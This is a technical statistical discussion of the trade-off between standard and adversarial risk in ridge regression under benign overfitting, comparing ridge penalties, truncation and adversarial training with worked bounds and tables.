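In the first piece, the eigenvalues of (I − M)Σ̂(I − M) are λ²s/(s + λ)². Since s/(s + λ)² is at most 1/(4λ), this piece is at most ‖θ‖²λ/4. For the second piece, let ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ be the largest error that the sample covariance makes for the variance in any one direction. The vector (I − M)θ is no longer than θ, so the second piece is at most ‖θ‖²‖Σ̂ − Σ‖. Together,

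signal error ≤ ‖θ‖²(λ/4 + ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖).

The first term goes to 0 because λ does. For the second, Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, prove that the expected value of ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is at most a constant times the larger of

√(λ₁ tr(Σ)/n) and tr(Σ)/n.

Both go to 0 under the assumptions. The number of features p does not appear in this bound, so p can be far larger than n. The result covers Gaussian inputs and the more general inputs that Hao and Zhang assume.

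**Both risks.** Standard risk therefore goes to 0. The signal part of the squared norm is at most ‖θ‖² and its noise part vanishes, so the average squared norm is at most ‖θ‖² in the limit. The adversary's largest squared error on an input is (|e| + α‖θ̂‖)², and averaging it with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

adversarial risk ≤ (√(standard risk) + α√(E‖θ̂‖²))².

The right side is at most α²‖θ‖² in the limit, which is the adversarial risk of the true coefficients.

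Adversarial risk converges to α²‖θ‖² if θ is fixed and each fixed direction keeps a positive variance as n grows, as in both examples. The squared error of the coefficient in direction i is at most the standard risk divided by that direction's variance λᵢ, so each coefficient converges to its true value as standard risk goes to zero. If part of the signal lies in directions whose variance vanishes, the estimator may never recover that part, and adversarial risk can end up below α²‖θ‖².

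### Benign overfitting makes the argument work

The assumption that tr(Σ)/n goes to 0 is nearly automatic in the setting of Theorem 2. The k* leading directions have a total variance of at most k*λ₁, and the tail has total variance T, so

tr(Σ)/n ≤ λ₁k*/n + τ.

The first term vanishes because benign overfitting requires k*/n to go to 0. The second term vanishes if λ₁ is bounded and the leading coefficients do not shrink to 0, as the earlier discussion of the noise threshold showed.

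If the leading coefficients do shrink to 0, the variance of the true values also goes to 0, and a penalty large enough to make the estimator predict about 0 everywhere sends both risks to 0. An absolute trade-off is therefore impossible whenever λ₁, ‖θ‖ and σ² are bounded and overfitting is benign, because some sequence of penalties makes standard risk vanish while adversarial risk stays bounded.

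### Fixed penalties and tuning on clean data

Even if "any single choice" of λ means a penalty that does not change with n, a fixed λ > 0 can make the limit of standard risk arbitrarily small. The bounds in the general argument show that this limit is at most ‖θ‖²λ/4, while the noise part of the norm goes to 0. The table for the first example seems to support reading the phrase this way, since adversarial risk diverges at λ = 0 and standard risk does not vanish at any fixed λ > 0.

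With λ = 0.01 in the first example, this limit is at most 0.0085, and the formulas above give a value of about 0.001. In the limit, the estimator's squared norm is no larger than that of the true coefficient vector, but this takes a lot of data, since the bound on the noise part of the squared norm falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 215,000.

The rate matters most to a statistician who chooses λ by the estimator's error on clean data. The non-negative penalty with the lowest standard risk gives a risk no higher than the ridgeless estimator's, so its ratio in Theorem 2 is at most 1. If ‖θ‖ does not vanish, its adversarial risk therefore diverges. In the first example, any penalty that keeps the ridgeless rate is at most of order n^(−1/2), and the squared norm still grows like n^(1/4). To control both risks, the statistician has to choose a penalty of larger order than validation on clean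 data would select.

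## When does the trade-off disappear?

Theorem 2 requires benign overfitting, label noise above the threshold T/n, and Hao and Zhang's trade-off condition on the data (Condition 2 in their paper). If any of these fails, some penalty may control the coefficient norm without slowing the convergence of standard risk. Peng and Yang describe earlier linear results, including Theorem 2, as highly dependent on the data distribution and the linear model. For ridge regression, we can work out which properties of the data matter.

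### What the trade-off condition requires

A trade-off in rate exists if every penalty large enough to bound the noise part of the squared norm makes the signal error of larger order than the whole ridgeless standard risk. Condition 2 is meant to guarantee this. Informally, it requires that the variances and the signal both decrease slowly from one principal direction to the next, and that the noise not be too large relative to the signal.

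To express slow decay, Hao and Zhang define a "cross effective rank",

s_w = (Σ_{i>w} λᵢθᵢ²)(Σ_{i>w} λᵢ) / (‖θ‖²λ_{w+1}²).

This is the effective rank r_w multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is large only if much of the signal lies beyond direction w. Some index w below k* must satisfy

s_w ≥ n√(max{k*/n, n/R_{k*}}),

and w* is the smallest such index. Beyond the first few directions, then, much of the variance and a fair share of the signal must remain.

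With a penalty of λ_{w+1}, standard risk is at least about Σ_{i>w} λᵢθᵢ², and the noise part of the squared norm is at least about σ²Σ_{i>w} λᵢ/(nλ_{w+1}²). Their product is σ²‖θ‖²s_w/n. If the norm stays bounded, standard risk is therefore at least of order σ²‖θ‖²√(max{k*/n, n/R_{k*}}). The noise part of the ridgeless standard risk has no square root, and the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself.

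Condition 2 also requires the signal error to grow by a diverging factor when the penalty rises from λ_{k*+1} to an eigenvalue of larger order. This excludes problems in which most of the signal error comes from directions that even the ridgeless fit misses, because a penalty can't increase that error much. Lastly, the noise must be weak enough that a penalty of size λ_{w*} removes nearly all of it from the coefficients.

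In Hao and Zhang's first example, the variances are close to 1/i and s_w is of order w√n/log² w. Here s_w has to reach n^(3/4), which it does near w = n^(1/4), up to logarithms. That w is below k* = √n once n is large enough, which takes roughly 10¹¹ examples when b = 1 and the constants are included. But in the same example, a robust penalty already made standard risk five times as large at n = 10,000, so the inequality is a poor guide to what happens at a particular sample size.

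Hao and Zhang present the three requirements as sufficient for a trade-off but don't show that all three are necessary. A simple family of problems shows that the requirement on s_w is not necessary.

### A direct test

Using Tsigler and Bartlett's matching bounds, we can often compare a penalised estimator directly with the ridgeless one, without Condition 2. The comparison is easiest in the earlier example with one strong feature and p weak, irrelevant features with total variance T.

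There the noise part of the squared norm is σ²τ/κ², where τ = T/n and κ = λ + τ. Keeping it bounded requires κ² to be at least of order σ²τ, and the signal error is about κ². The ridgeless standard risk is about τ² + σ²/n + σ²n/p. A trade-off therefore exists exactly when σ²τ is of larger order than each of these three terms, which means that

- σ² is of larger order than τ (the noise threshold),
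- T diverges, and
- T is of larger order than n²/p.

Condition 2 is stricter. Here k* = 1, so w* can only be 0, and s₀ = 1 + T must be at least √n and at least n√(n/p). The noise requirement then refers to an eigenvalue λ₀ that does not exist, so it has no effect. The next table applies both tests to four versions of the example, with σ² = 1 and n = 10,000. The "cost of robustness" is the standard risk at κ = √τ divided by the ridgeless standard risk. At this κ, the noise part of the squared norm is 1.

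| Total weak variance T | Weak features p | s₀ | Level required | Cost of robustness | Cost as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n = 100 | n² = 10⁸ | 101 | 100 | 28 | diverges |
| n^(1/4) = 10 | n² = 10⁸ | 11 | 100 | 5.1 | diverges |
| 1 | n² = 10⁸ | 2 | 100 | 0.98 | tends to 1 |
| √n = 100 | n^(3/2) = 10⁶ | 101 | 1,000 | 0.83 | tends to 1 |

The original example, in the top row, only just meets the requirement on s₀. With T = 10 the requirement fails by a wide margin, but the trade-off remains, and its size grows like T/2. The trade-off against the ridgeless estimator disappears in the last two rows.

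### When the weak features have little variance

The version with T = 1, which has a few features of variance 1 and a great many whose variances add up to 1, is a common example in research on benign overfitting. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) uses it under the name "junk features". In the table below, the penalty increases from zero and the attack budget is 0.014, again 1% of the typical input length.

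| λ | κ | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00020 | 10,001 | 2.0 |
| 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.00010 | 101 | 0.022 |
| 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.00020 | 2.0 | 0.0010 |

Raising the effective penalty a hundredfold cuts the squared norm of the coefficients from about 10,000 to about 2, and standard risk ends up where it began. Because the weak features have so little variance, the ridgeless fit barely shrinks the strong coefficient, and its signal error is only 0.00000001, while noise contributes 0.0002 to the risk. The signal error can therefore grow by a factor of ten thousand before it is comparable to the noise contribution, and by then the penalty has removed nearly all of the noise from the coefficients.

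With T = 100 there is no such slack, because signal error already makes up a third of the ridgeless standard risk.

The ridgeless estimator is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when T = 1. Its coefficient norm is 100, ten times as large as with T = 100. Theorem 1 applies to both versions, but the conflict that Theorem 2 describes is absent when T = 1.

### When the labels have little noise

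If σ² is at most a constant times τ, the noise part of the ridgeless estimator's squared norm stays bounded. The estimator is then already robust in Hao and Zhang's sense, without any sacrifice in standard risk.

The trade-off weakens gradually as σ² falls toward the threshold. In the original example, where τ = 0.01, reducing the noise part of the squared norm to 1 multiplies standard risk by 28 when σ² = 1 and by 8 when σ² = 0.1. When σ² = 0.01, the noise part is already 1 without a penalty.

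Below the threshold, adversarial risk stays bounded without a penalty, though a penalty can still lower it, as in the noiseless example of Donhauser and colleagues.

Hao and Zhang also say a classification result is consistent with theirs. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2023) shows that adversarially trained linear classifiers can memorise noisy training data and still generalise well, which Hao and Zhang attribute to low noise. The agreement is loose, because the training method and measure of error differ from those in ridge regression.

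### When the true coefficients vanish

Hao and Zhang's Remark 5 describes another exception. If ‖θ‖ goes to 0 as n grows, a larger penalty has little signal to destroy, so it can lower adversarial risk at no cost in rate. The exact statement of Theorem 2 allows for this, since the quantity that must diverge is

standard risk at λ / (‖θ‖² × ridgeless standard risk) + adversarial risk / α².

When ‖θ‖ goes to 0, the first term can diverge even if the two standard risks go to 0 at the same rate.

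If the strong coefficient in the original example is 0.1 instead of 1, raising λ from 0 to 0.09 lowers both the squared norm, from 100 to 1.0, and the standard risk, from 0.00020 to 0.00017. With the strong coefficient at 1, the same change in λ multiplied standard risk by 28.

The trade-off disappears here only if adversarial risk is measured in absolute terms; it remains when the model's sensitivity is compared with that of the true function. The true coefficient vector has a squared norm of only 0.01, so the penalised model is still ten times as sensitive to input shifts as the true function. Reducing the squared norm of the model's coefficients to 0.0125 requires λ = 0.99, which raises standard risk to 0.0025. This is 13 times the ridgeless value and a quarter of the variance of the true values.

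Likewise, multiplying every label by 10 raises the strong coefficient to 1 and the noise variance to 100, but changes only the units of the ridge regression problem. A model that meets a robustness criterion before the rescaling may not meet it afterwards.

### When variances or signal decay quickly

Hao and Zhang explain the effect of fast decay using a different estimator, which keeps only the first few principal directions. Ridge regression can also avoid the trade-off, for a different reason in each of the two cases.

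Take variances that decay quickly first, such as λᵢ = 1/i² for every n. Overfitting is not benign for this spectrum, so Theorem 2 says nothing about it. To see what happens instead, one needs formulas that remain accurate when the ridgeless estimator predicts badly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, use the limit

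standard risk ≈ (signal error + σ²D/n) / (1 − D/n), with D = Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²,

where the signal error is Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ²(κ/(λᵢ + κ))² and κ solves n(1 − λ/κ) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). The approximations used so far leave out the denominator, which is close to 1 when overfitting is benign.

For λᵢ = 1/i² and no penalty, D is about n/2, so noise alone makes the standard risk about σ². With n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, κ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the noise part of the squared norm, σ²/κ, is about 40 million. If the signal is a coefficient of 1 on the first direction, the penalty with the lowest standard risk is about 0.013. It gives a standard risk of 0.0008 and a squared norm of about 1.0, so tuning the penalty on clean data greatly reduces both the standard risk and the norm in this example.

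The same happens for any fixed spectrum λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, as long as ‖θ‖ and σ² stay bounded and neither vanishes. Up to constants, the noise error is σ²/(nκ^(1/a)), and the noise part of the squared norm is the noise error divided by κ. At the penalty that is best for clean inputs, the noise error is at most a constant times the signal error, because otherwise a larger penalty would lower their sum. The signal error is at most ‖θ‖²κ/4, so the noise part of the squared norm is at most a constant, and this penalty also keeps the coefficient norm bounded.

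An example with fast-decaying signal keeps the slowly decaying spectrum and the noise σ² = n^(−1/4) of Hao and Zhang's first example, but puts all of the signal in the first direction. The penalty λ = n^(−3/8) still bounds the norm. The signal error is now of order κ² = n^(−3/4), because no signal lies in the directions that the penalty suppresses. The noise part of the ridgeless standard risk is also of order n^(−3/4), so the robust estimator converges at the ridgeless rate. At n = 10,000, the penalty raises standard risk from about 0.0011 to about 0.0018. This is less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of five when the signal is spread out.

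### When the number of features is fixed

Bartlett and colleagues showed that benign overfitting needs many more directions than examples. If p stays fixed while n grows, n eventually exceeds p, and the model can no longer fit noisy labels exactly. No critical index exists either, because r_k is never larger than p. Ridge regression without a penalty is then ordinary least squares. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, κ is 0 and D is p, so the standard risk is about σ²p/(n − p) for any variances, just as it is when the variances are equal and p < n. For Gaussian features, the noise adds about σ²(1/λ₁ + ... + 1/λ_p)/(n − p) to the squared norm. Both quantities go to 0 as n grows, so in the limit least squares is accurate and as robust as the true function, even without a penalty.

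Low-variance features can delay this. With one feature of variance 1, a hundred of variance 0.01 and σ² = 1, least squares on 10,000 examples has a standard risk of 0.010, and noise adds about 1.0 to the squared norm. With a million examples, these fall to 0.0001 and 0.01. If the hundred variances were 0.0001 instead, standard risk would be the same, but noise would add a hundred times as much to the squared norm at both sample sizes.

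### The choice of benchmark

In the last row of the earlier table, where T = 100 and p = 10⁶, robustness appeared not to increase standard risk. This was due to the estimator used for comparison. The table below gives three penalties for this version, with an attack budget of 0.1.

| Penalty | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, ridgeless | 0.0102 | 101 | 1.18 |
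| λ = 0.022, best for clean inputs | 0.0020 | 10.5 | 0.13 |
| λ = 0.09 | 0.0084 | 1.8 | 0.047 |

Compared with the ridgeless estimator, λ = 0.09 is better on both counts. Compared with the penalty tuned for clean inputs, it has about a third of the adversarial risk and four times the standard risk. (The formula of Wang and colleagues puts the ridgeless standard risk at 0.0103 and leaves the other two unchanged to the digits shown.)

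The ridgeless estimator does badly here because 10⁶ weak features are too few to absorb the noise without much added risk. They contribute σ²n/p = 0.01 to its standard risk, and a modest penalty removes most of that. With 10⁸ weak features, the ridgeless standard risk falls to 0.0003, while the standard risk at λ = 0.09 hardly changes, from 0.0084 to 0.0083. The trade-off therefore appears in the original example because the ridgeless estimator improves, not because the robust estimator gets worse.

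The difference persists as n grows. With T = √n and p = n^(3/2), the ridgeless and robust estimators both have standard risk of order n^(−1/2), while the tuned estimator has standard risk of order n^(−3/4) and a squared norm that grows like n^(1/4). So the trade-off in rate remains when the comparison is with tuned ridge regression. With σ² = 1 and benign overfitting, it disappears in this family only if T stays bounded. When T = 1, the robust penalty gives about twice the standard risk of the tuned penalty, and that factor does not grow.

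Zhou and colleagues argue for comparing against tuned ridge, because this separates the harm done by overfitting from the difficulty of the problem, and because validation on held-out data comes close to it in practice. Their "cost of overfitting" is the ridgeless test error divided by the lowest test error of any ridge penalty. They show that it tends to 1 whenever k*/n and n/R_{k*} go to 0, whatever the true function is. But their test errors include the noise variance σ², which would hide the difference in rate that Theorem 2 is about. In the version with 10⁶ weak features, the standard risks differ by a factor of five, but the cost of overfitting is about 1.0102/1.0020, or 1.008.

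Hao and Zhang's benchmark, the ridgeless estimator, suits the question of whether a penalty can reduce a benignly overfitted model's adversarial risk without raising its standard risk. For someone who already tunes λ on clean data and wants to know how much standard risk robustness would add, the tuned estimator is the relevant benchmark. Its standard risk is never higher than the ridgeless estimator's, so every trade-off that Theorem 2 establishes also holds against tuned ridge. Some problems outside the theorem also have a trade-off under this stricter comparison.

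## Do other estimators or other attacks escape the trade-off?

Theorem 2 applies to ridge regression with any penalty, but not to other estimators. Another method may therefore avoid the trade-off on the same data, and a simple one does in both of Hao and Zhang's examples.

### Keeping only the leading directions

Principal component regression, or truncation, keeps the first d principal directions of the data, fits least squares along them, and sets the coefficients in all other directions to zero. If the kept directions have sample variances s₁, ..., s_d, the noise part of the squared norm is

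(σ²/n)(1/s₁ + ... + 1/s_d).

The tail adds nothing to this sum. Ridge shrinkage changes only gradually with s, so a penalty that removes the noise in the tail also shrinks the leading coefficients.

The table uses the earlier example with one strong feature, 10⁸ weak features, n = 10,000, σ² = 1 and an attack budget of 0.1. In the third row, the statistician knows that the strong feature is the leading direction. In the last row, the statistician computes the leading direction from the training inputs, so it includes a small component along the weak features. This lowers the strong coefficient to 1/(1 + τ) ≈ 0.99.

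| Estimator | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless | 0.0003 | 101 | 1.04 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.09 | 0.0083 | 1.8 | 0.046 |
| Truncation, known direction | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.012 |
| Truncation, estimated direction | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.012 |

Truncation has lower standard risk than the ridgeless estimator and lower adversarial risk than the robust ridge estimator. This holds as n grows, with T = √n and p = n², so the conflict in this example is a limitation of ridge regression, not of the problem itself.

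The reason is that the methods weight the training inputs differently. All of these estimates except the one with the known direction are weighted sums of those inputs. Ridge regression weights input i in proportion to the part of its label that the strong coefficient leaves unexplained, which is mostly noise. Truncation with the estimated direction weights input i in proportion to its strong feature zᵢ, so the label noise affects only the overall scale of the coefficient vector.

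### Truncation when the signal decays slowly

Hao and Zhang suggest truncation for problems in which the variances or the signal decays quickly, but they prove no theorem about it. They write that when both decay slowly, no approximate solution combines a good rate with good robustness. Theorem 2 does not prove this claim, and their first example contradicts it.

In that example the variances are close to 1/i, the squared coefficients are 1/(i log²(i + 1)) and σ² = n^(−1/4). Suppose the statistician knows the principal directions and keeps d of them. The omitted signal adds about 1/(d log² d) to standard risk, and noise adds about n^(−5/4)d. The noise part of the squared norm is about n^(−5/4)d²/2. With d = √n, standard risk has the same order as in ridgeless regression, n^(−1/2)/log² n, and the noise part of the squared norm goes to 0 like n^(−1/4). With a robust ridge penalty, standard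 risk converged n^(1/8) times more slowly. In Hao and Zhang's second example, keeping n^(1/4) directions also preserves the ridgeless rate and removes the noise from the norm.

At n = 10,000, keeping 100 directions gives a standard risk of 0.0013, a squared norm of 3.2 and an adversarial risk of 0.044. The ridge estimator with λ = 0.032 has the same squared norm, but its standard risk is 0.0095 and its adversarial risk is 0.070. The exact cut-off matters little here, since keeping 20 or 200 directions gives standard risks of 0.0035 and 0.0022, and adversarial risks of about 0.05.

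### Choosing the cut-off from data

Hao and Zhang object that the right cut-off depends on the spectrum, which the statistician usually does not know, and that practitioners more often train large models without truncation. The calculation above also assumes that the directions are known.

In the first example, a rule based only on the training inputs comes close to the same result. Keep each sample direction whose variance is at least t, where t is a sufficiently large constant times the average squared input length divided by n. Here t is of order n^(−1/2). Koltchinskii and Lounici's bound, applied to suitably rescaled inputs, implies that with high probability

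true variance ≤ 2 × sample variance + t

in every direction at once. The true variance is therefore below 3t in every dropped direction, so the signal error is at most 3t‖θ‖². The same bound limits the number of kept directions to order √n, so noise adds at most order n^(−3/4) to standard risk and n^(−1/4) to the squared norm.

Standard risk is thus at most of order n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/2)/log² n for the ridgeless estimator and n^(−3/8)/log² n for robust ridge. The extra factor of log² n may come from the bound rather than the method. Either way, the method avoids robust ridge's slowdown of n^(1/8) relative to the ridgeless estimator. The constant in t still has to be chosen, and the choice could matter at moderate sample sizes.

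*Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (Huang, Hogg and Villar, 2020) studies truncation with estimated directions in more detail. Standard risk stays bounded for every d below n if the total variance divided by the largest variance is of smaller order than n and the d-th variance stays away from zero. With the true directions, the risk instead peaks as d approaches n.

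Huang and colleagues also report that truncation improves robustness, but against an adversary who adds a point to the training set rather than one who shifts a test input. When p exceeds n, an added point can damage the ridgeless fit without limit by creating a tiny positive sample variance that the fit then divides by. Truncation and ridge regression are much less susceptible. In both kinds of attack, the harm comes from dividing by small variances.

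### Adversarial training as a changing ridge penalty

Adversarial training seems a more direct remedy because it minimises the error under attack on the training data. For a training budget ε, its loss is the ridge objective with λ = ε², plus the term 2ε‖b‖ × mean |eᵢ|, where eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀb is the residual on example i.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, minimise this kind of loss by solving a series of weighted ridge problems. When no residual is zero, the solution is the ridge fit with

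weight on example i = 1 + ε‖b‖/|eᵢ|,

λ = ε² + ε × mean |eᵢ| / ‖b‖.

The penalty therefore adjusts to the size of the residuals. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent on the same type of loss. In its simulations with noiseless labels, the ratio of the coefficient norm to the root mean squared error appears to converge. If it does, the equivalent ridge penalty also converges.

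The weights favour examples with small residuals, and when ε is small enough the method fits every noisy label exactly. To see when this happens, write the ridgeless estimate as Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ. Allowing residuals eᵢ shortens it by at most Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ/‖θ̂‖. The loss can fall only if ε times this saving exceeds the mean absolute residual, which is impossible when

ε ≤ ‖θ̂‖/(n × max |aᵢ|).

In the example with one strong feature, the right side is about 0.025. Adversarial training with a budget below this value returns the ridgeless estimator, whose squared norm is 101.

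Solving the optimality conditions for two larger training budgets gives the following values. The test budget is still 0.1.

| Training budget ε | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 43 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 1.1 | 0.055 |

Training at the test budget gives a model whose squared norm is still more than 40% of the ridgeless estimator's. This model's mean squared error under attack is 0.88 on the training data, about a third of its value on fresh noisy labels, because the model fits part of the training noise.

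### Why adversarial training does not beat ridge in this example

Let hᵢ be the part of training label i that the weak features reproduce, and let b₁ be the strong coefficient. Because the weak parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal,

b₁ ≈ average of hᵢzᵢ / τ,

squared norm of the weak coefficients ≈ average of hᵢ² / τ.

Under both ridge regression and adversarial training, hᵢ depends on example i only through what the strong feature leaves unexplained, yᵢ − b₁zᵢ. This remainder has variance v = σ² + (1 − b₁)². If the noise is Gaussian, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

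squared norm of the weak coefficients ≥ vτ(b₁/(1 − b₁))².

Ridge regression reaches this bound because its hᵢ is proportional to the remainder, so adversarial training cannot produce a shorter vector than ridge does for the same strong coefficient. The signal error of adversarial training is (1 − b₁)², so it faces the same trade-off as ridge. Truncation with the estimated direction avoids this trade-off because its hᵢ is proportional to zᵢ and contains almost no label noise.

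This argument covers one family of problems with Gaussian noise. If the noise had occasional extreme values, a method less sensitive to large residuals could do better than ridge.

### Kernel training with adversarial features

Kernel regression fits a linear model to a transformed version of each input, often with infinitely many features. Ribeiro and colleagues let the adversary shift these features instead of the input, because the worst shift then has an exact formula, the same one as in the linear case. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss from any input shift that moves the features by no more than the budget.

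Their two main theorems concern clean error at the training inputs,

(1/n) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ))²,

where f* is the true function. Write R for the norm of f*, σ for the noise level and δ for the training budget. For kernels normalised so that every input has feature length 1, let g = 1/√n. With high probability under Gaussian noise, and with small corrections to g, the error is at most

2(Rλ + σg)²/λ for kernel ridge regression,

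4(2σR/δ + R²)(δ + g)² for adversarial training.

The best λ in the first bound is σg/R, which requires knowing the noise level relative to the signal. Setting δ = g in the second bound doesn't require this knowledge and makes the bound of order σR/√n, plus a smaller term. This works because the equivalent ridge penalty, ε × mean |eᵢ|/‖b‖, is already about σg/R when residuals are about σ and the fitted norm is about R.

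However, the constants are better for ridge. With n = 10,000, R = 1 and σ = 0.01, the bounds are 0.0008 for ridge with the best λ, 0.020 for ridge with λ = g and 0.0048 for adversarial training with δ = g. At σ = 0.1, the same three bounds are 0.008, 0.024 and 0.034. Adversarial training therefore gets a better guarantee than untuned ridge by adapting to the noise level only when noise is low. Ribeiro and colleagues give a second pair of bounds, which have the usual order σ²p/n for a linear kernel when the penalty or training budget is small enough.

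Neither pair bounds adversarial risk. They also do not describe benign overfitting, because a model that fits every label exactly has an error of about σ² at the training inputs, no matter how well it predicts elsewhere.

The evidence on attacks is experimental. Ribeiro and colleagues use Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, and report R², the share of label variance that predictions explain.

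| Method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Coordinate-wise attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, λ tuned on clean data | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial features, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial features, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial features, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Adversarial training with the default budget matches ridge on clean inputs and does better under both attacks. But the ridge penalty was tuned by cross-validation on clean data, which tends to give a penalty too small for robustness, so the comparison doesn't show how ridge would perform with a penalty tuned under attack. A larger training budget still reduces accuracy on clean inputs, as the last row shows.

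### Measuring the attack differently

So far the adversary's budget has limited the Euclidean length of the shift. An adversary might instead change every feature by up to α, or divide a total change of α among the features. In each case, the largest change in a linear prediction is α times a different measure of the coefficient vector's size, called the dual norm.

Take the coefficients (3, −4):

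- For a Euclidean budget, the dual norm is the Euclidean length, 5.
- For a coordinate-wise budget, it is the sum of absolute coefficients, 7. The adversary raises the first feature by α and lowers the second by α.
- For a total budget, it is the largest absolute coefficient, 4. The adversary spends everything on the second feature.

The earlier upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk still hold when the dual norm replaces ‖θ̂‖. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) extends the formula to models that first transform the inputs linearly. For these models, the relevant norm is the dual norm of the coefficients after they are converted back to the original input coordinates.

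Ribeiro and Schön found that adding features can affect Euclidean and coordinate-wise attacks in opposite ways. When the features have variance 1 and p is well above n, the ridgeless fit to noiseless data has a Euclidean norm of about √(n/p)‖θ‖, which falls as p grows. The absolute values of its coefficients still sum to about 0.8√n‖θ‖, because there are more coefficients as each gets smaller. With n = 100 and ‖θ‖ = 1, raising p from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the Euclidean norm from 0.32 to 0.03 but leaves the sum near 8.

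Ribeiro and Schön conjecture the result for the sum and support it with simulations. Their estimate of 0.8 agrees with √(2/π), the ratio of average absolute value to standard deviation for Gaussian coefficients. They also simulated features that are noisy measurements of 20 hidden factors. As they added features, clean error and Euclidean adversarial error fell, while coordinate-wise adversarial error rose.

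Part of the contrast depends on scale. Shifting each of the p features by α gives an attack of Euclidean length α√p, so an attack with fixed α gets longer as features are added. The Euclidean result also changes if each feature is divided by √p to keep the input length steady. The coefficients then grow by a factor of √p, so their Euclidean norm levels off instead of falling to 0.

### Coordinate-wise attacks on the running example

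Under coordinate-wise attacks, the trade-off in ridge regression can persist in the limit. In the example with one strong feature, each weak feature has a standard deviation of 0.001. Suppose the adversary can shift every feature by 1% of that standard deviation, or 0.00001.

| Coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Largest change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless | 80,000 | 0.8 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.09 | 8,000 | 0.08 |
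| Truncation, estimated direction | 790 | 0.008 |
| Truth | 1 | 0.00001 |

If the shift is a fraction f of a weak feature's standard deviation, ridge predictions can change by about 0.8fσT/(√n κ), which is 0.8fσ/κ when T = √n. Standard risk goes to 0 only if κ does, and the change in prediction then diverges. So no sequence of ridge penalties gives both vanishing standard risk and bounded adversarial risk, even though the attack barely changes the true function's value.

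This does not contradict the earlier proof that ridge can achieve both, because that proof assumed a fixed Euclidean budget. The coordinate-wise shift here has Euclidean length f√T, which grows with n but stays a fixed fraction of the typical input length. Truncation with the estimated direction limits the change in prediction to about 0.8f, so it avoids this stronger conflict too.

### When robustness costs no accuracy

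Dohmatob and Scetbon ask which conflicts remain for an arbitrary attack norm when the true coefficients are known. They consider the vector b that minimises

(b − θ)ᵀΣ(b − θ) + α² × (dual norm of b)².

No linear model has adversarial risk lower than this one's by more than a constant factor. Its prediction error, as a fraction of the root mean square of the true values, is called the "free lunch" threshold. A statistician who can tolerate at least that much error can have the best possible robustness, up to the constant factor, without losing any more accuracy. For Euclidean attacks, the minimiser is a ridge solution with λ = α². If the features have variance 1, the threshold is α²/(1 + α²), so an attack budget of α = 0.5 requires tolerating a 20% error.

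They then let the variances decrease like i^(−a), with a > 1, and the squared coefficients like i^(−c). For Euclidean attacks, if c > 1, ‖θ‖ stays bounded as features are added, and accurate models are also robust up to a constant factor. If c ≤ 1, ‖θ‖ diverges and accuracy conflicts with robustness even with unlimited data. Hao and Zhang assume a true function of bounded norm, so their trade-off comes from learning from limited, noisy data.

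A bounded Euclidean norm does not guarantee robustness to coordinate-wise attacks. Dohmatob and Scetbon give the example of features with variance 1 and coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The squared coefficients have a finite sum, but the coefficients of p features add up to about log p. With a million features and a coordinate-wise budget of 0.07, the adversary can change the true function's output by about 1.0. Keeping only the first 200 coefficients raises standard risk from 0 to 0.005 and lowers adversarial risk from 1.0 to about 0.22. A ridge penalty cannot drop the small coefficients like this when all variances are equal.

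### What any estimator can achieve

These comparisons involve particular estimators. A minimax rate describes the best worst-case risk that any estimator can guarantee over a whole class of problems. Peng and Yang (2025) derived this rate under attack for regression functions with smoothness β on a d-dimensional cube, where d is fixed and the inputs are spread over the whole cube. For squared error and a maximum shift of α, the rate is

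α^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The first term is the squared amount by which the true function can change within distance α, so no estimator can avoid it. The second is the usual minimax rate for clean inputs. For d = 1, β = 2 and n = 10,000, the second term is about 0.0006, ignoring constants. Attacks shorter than about 0.025 therefore do not change the rate, but at α = 0.1 the first term is 0.01 and dominates.

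Peng and Yang reach this rate by dividing the cube into cells and fitting a polynomial near each cell's centre. The fitting neighbourhood has the usual width for small attacks and a width proportional to α for large ones. Their proof bounds adversarial risk in terms of the change in the true function and the estimator's largest error near each input. An estimator whose error is small everywhere, not just on average, is therefore robust whenever the true function is. Some estimators achieve the clean rate at every input simultaneously, up to a logarithmic factor, so this class of problems has no trade-off in rate beyond that factor.

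Low average error does not guarantee low adversarial risk. Peng and Yang describe an estimator that is wrong only at exp(n) evenly spaced points. These errors do not affect its standard risk, because a random input almost never hits one of the points, but an adversary can reach one with a shift of exp(−n). Benign overfitting produces a similar gap between average and worst-case error. There, the large errors lie along a direction in which new inputs hardly vary.

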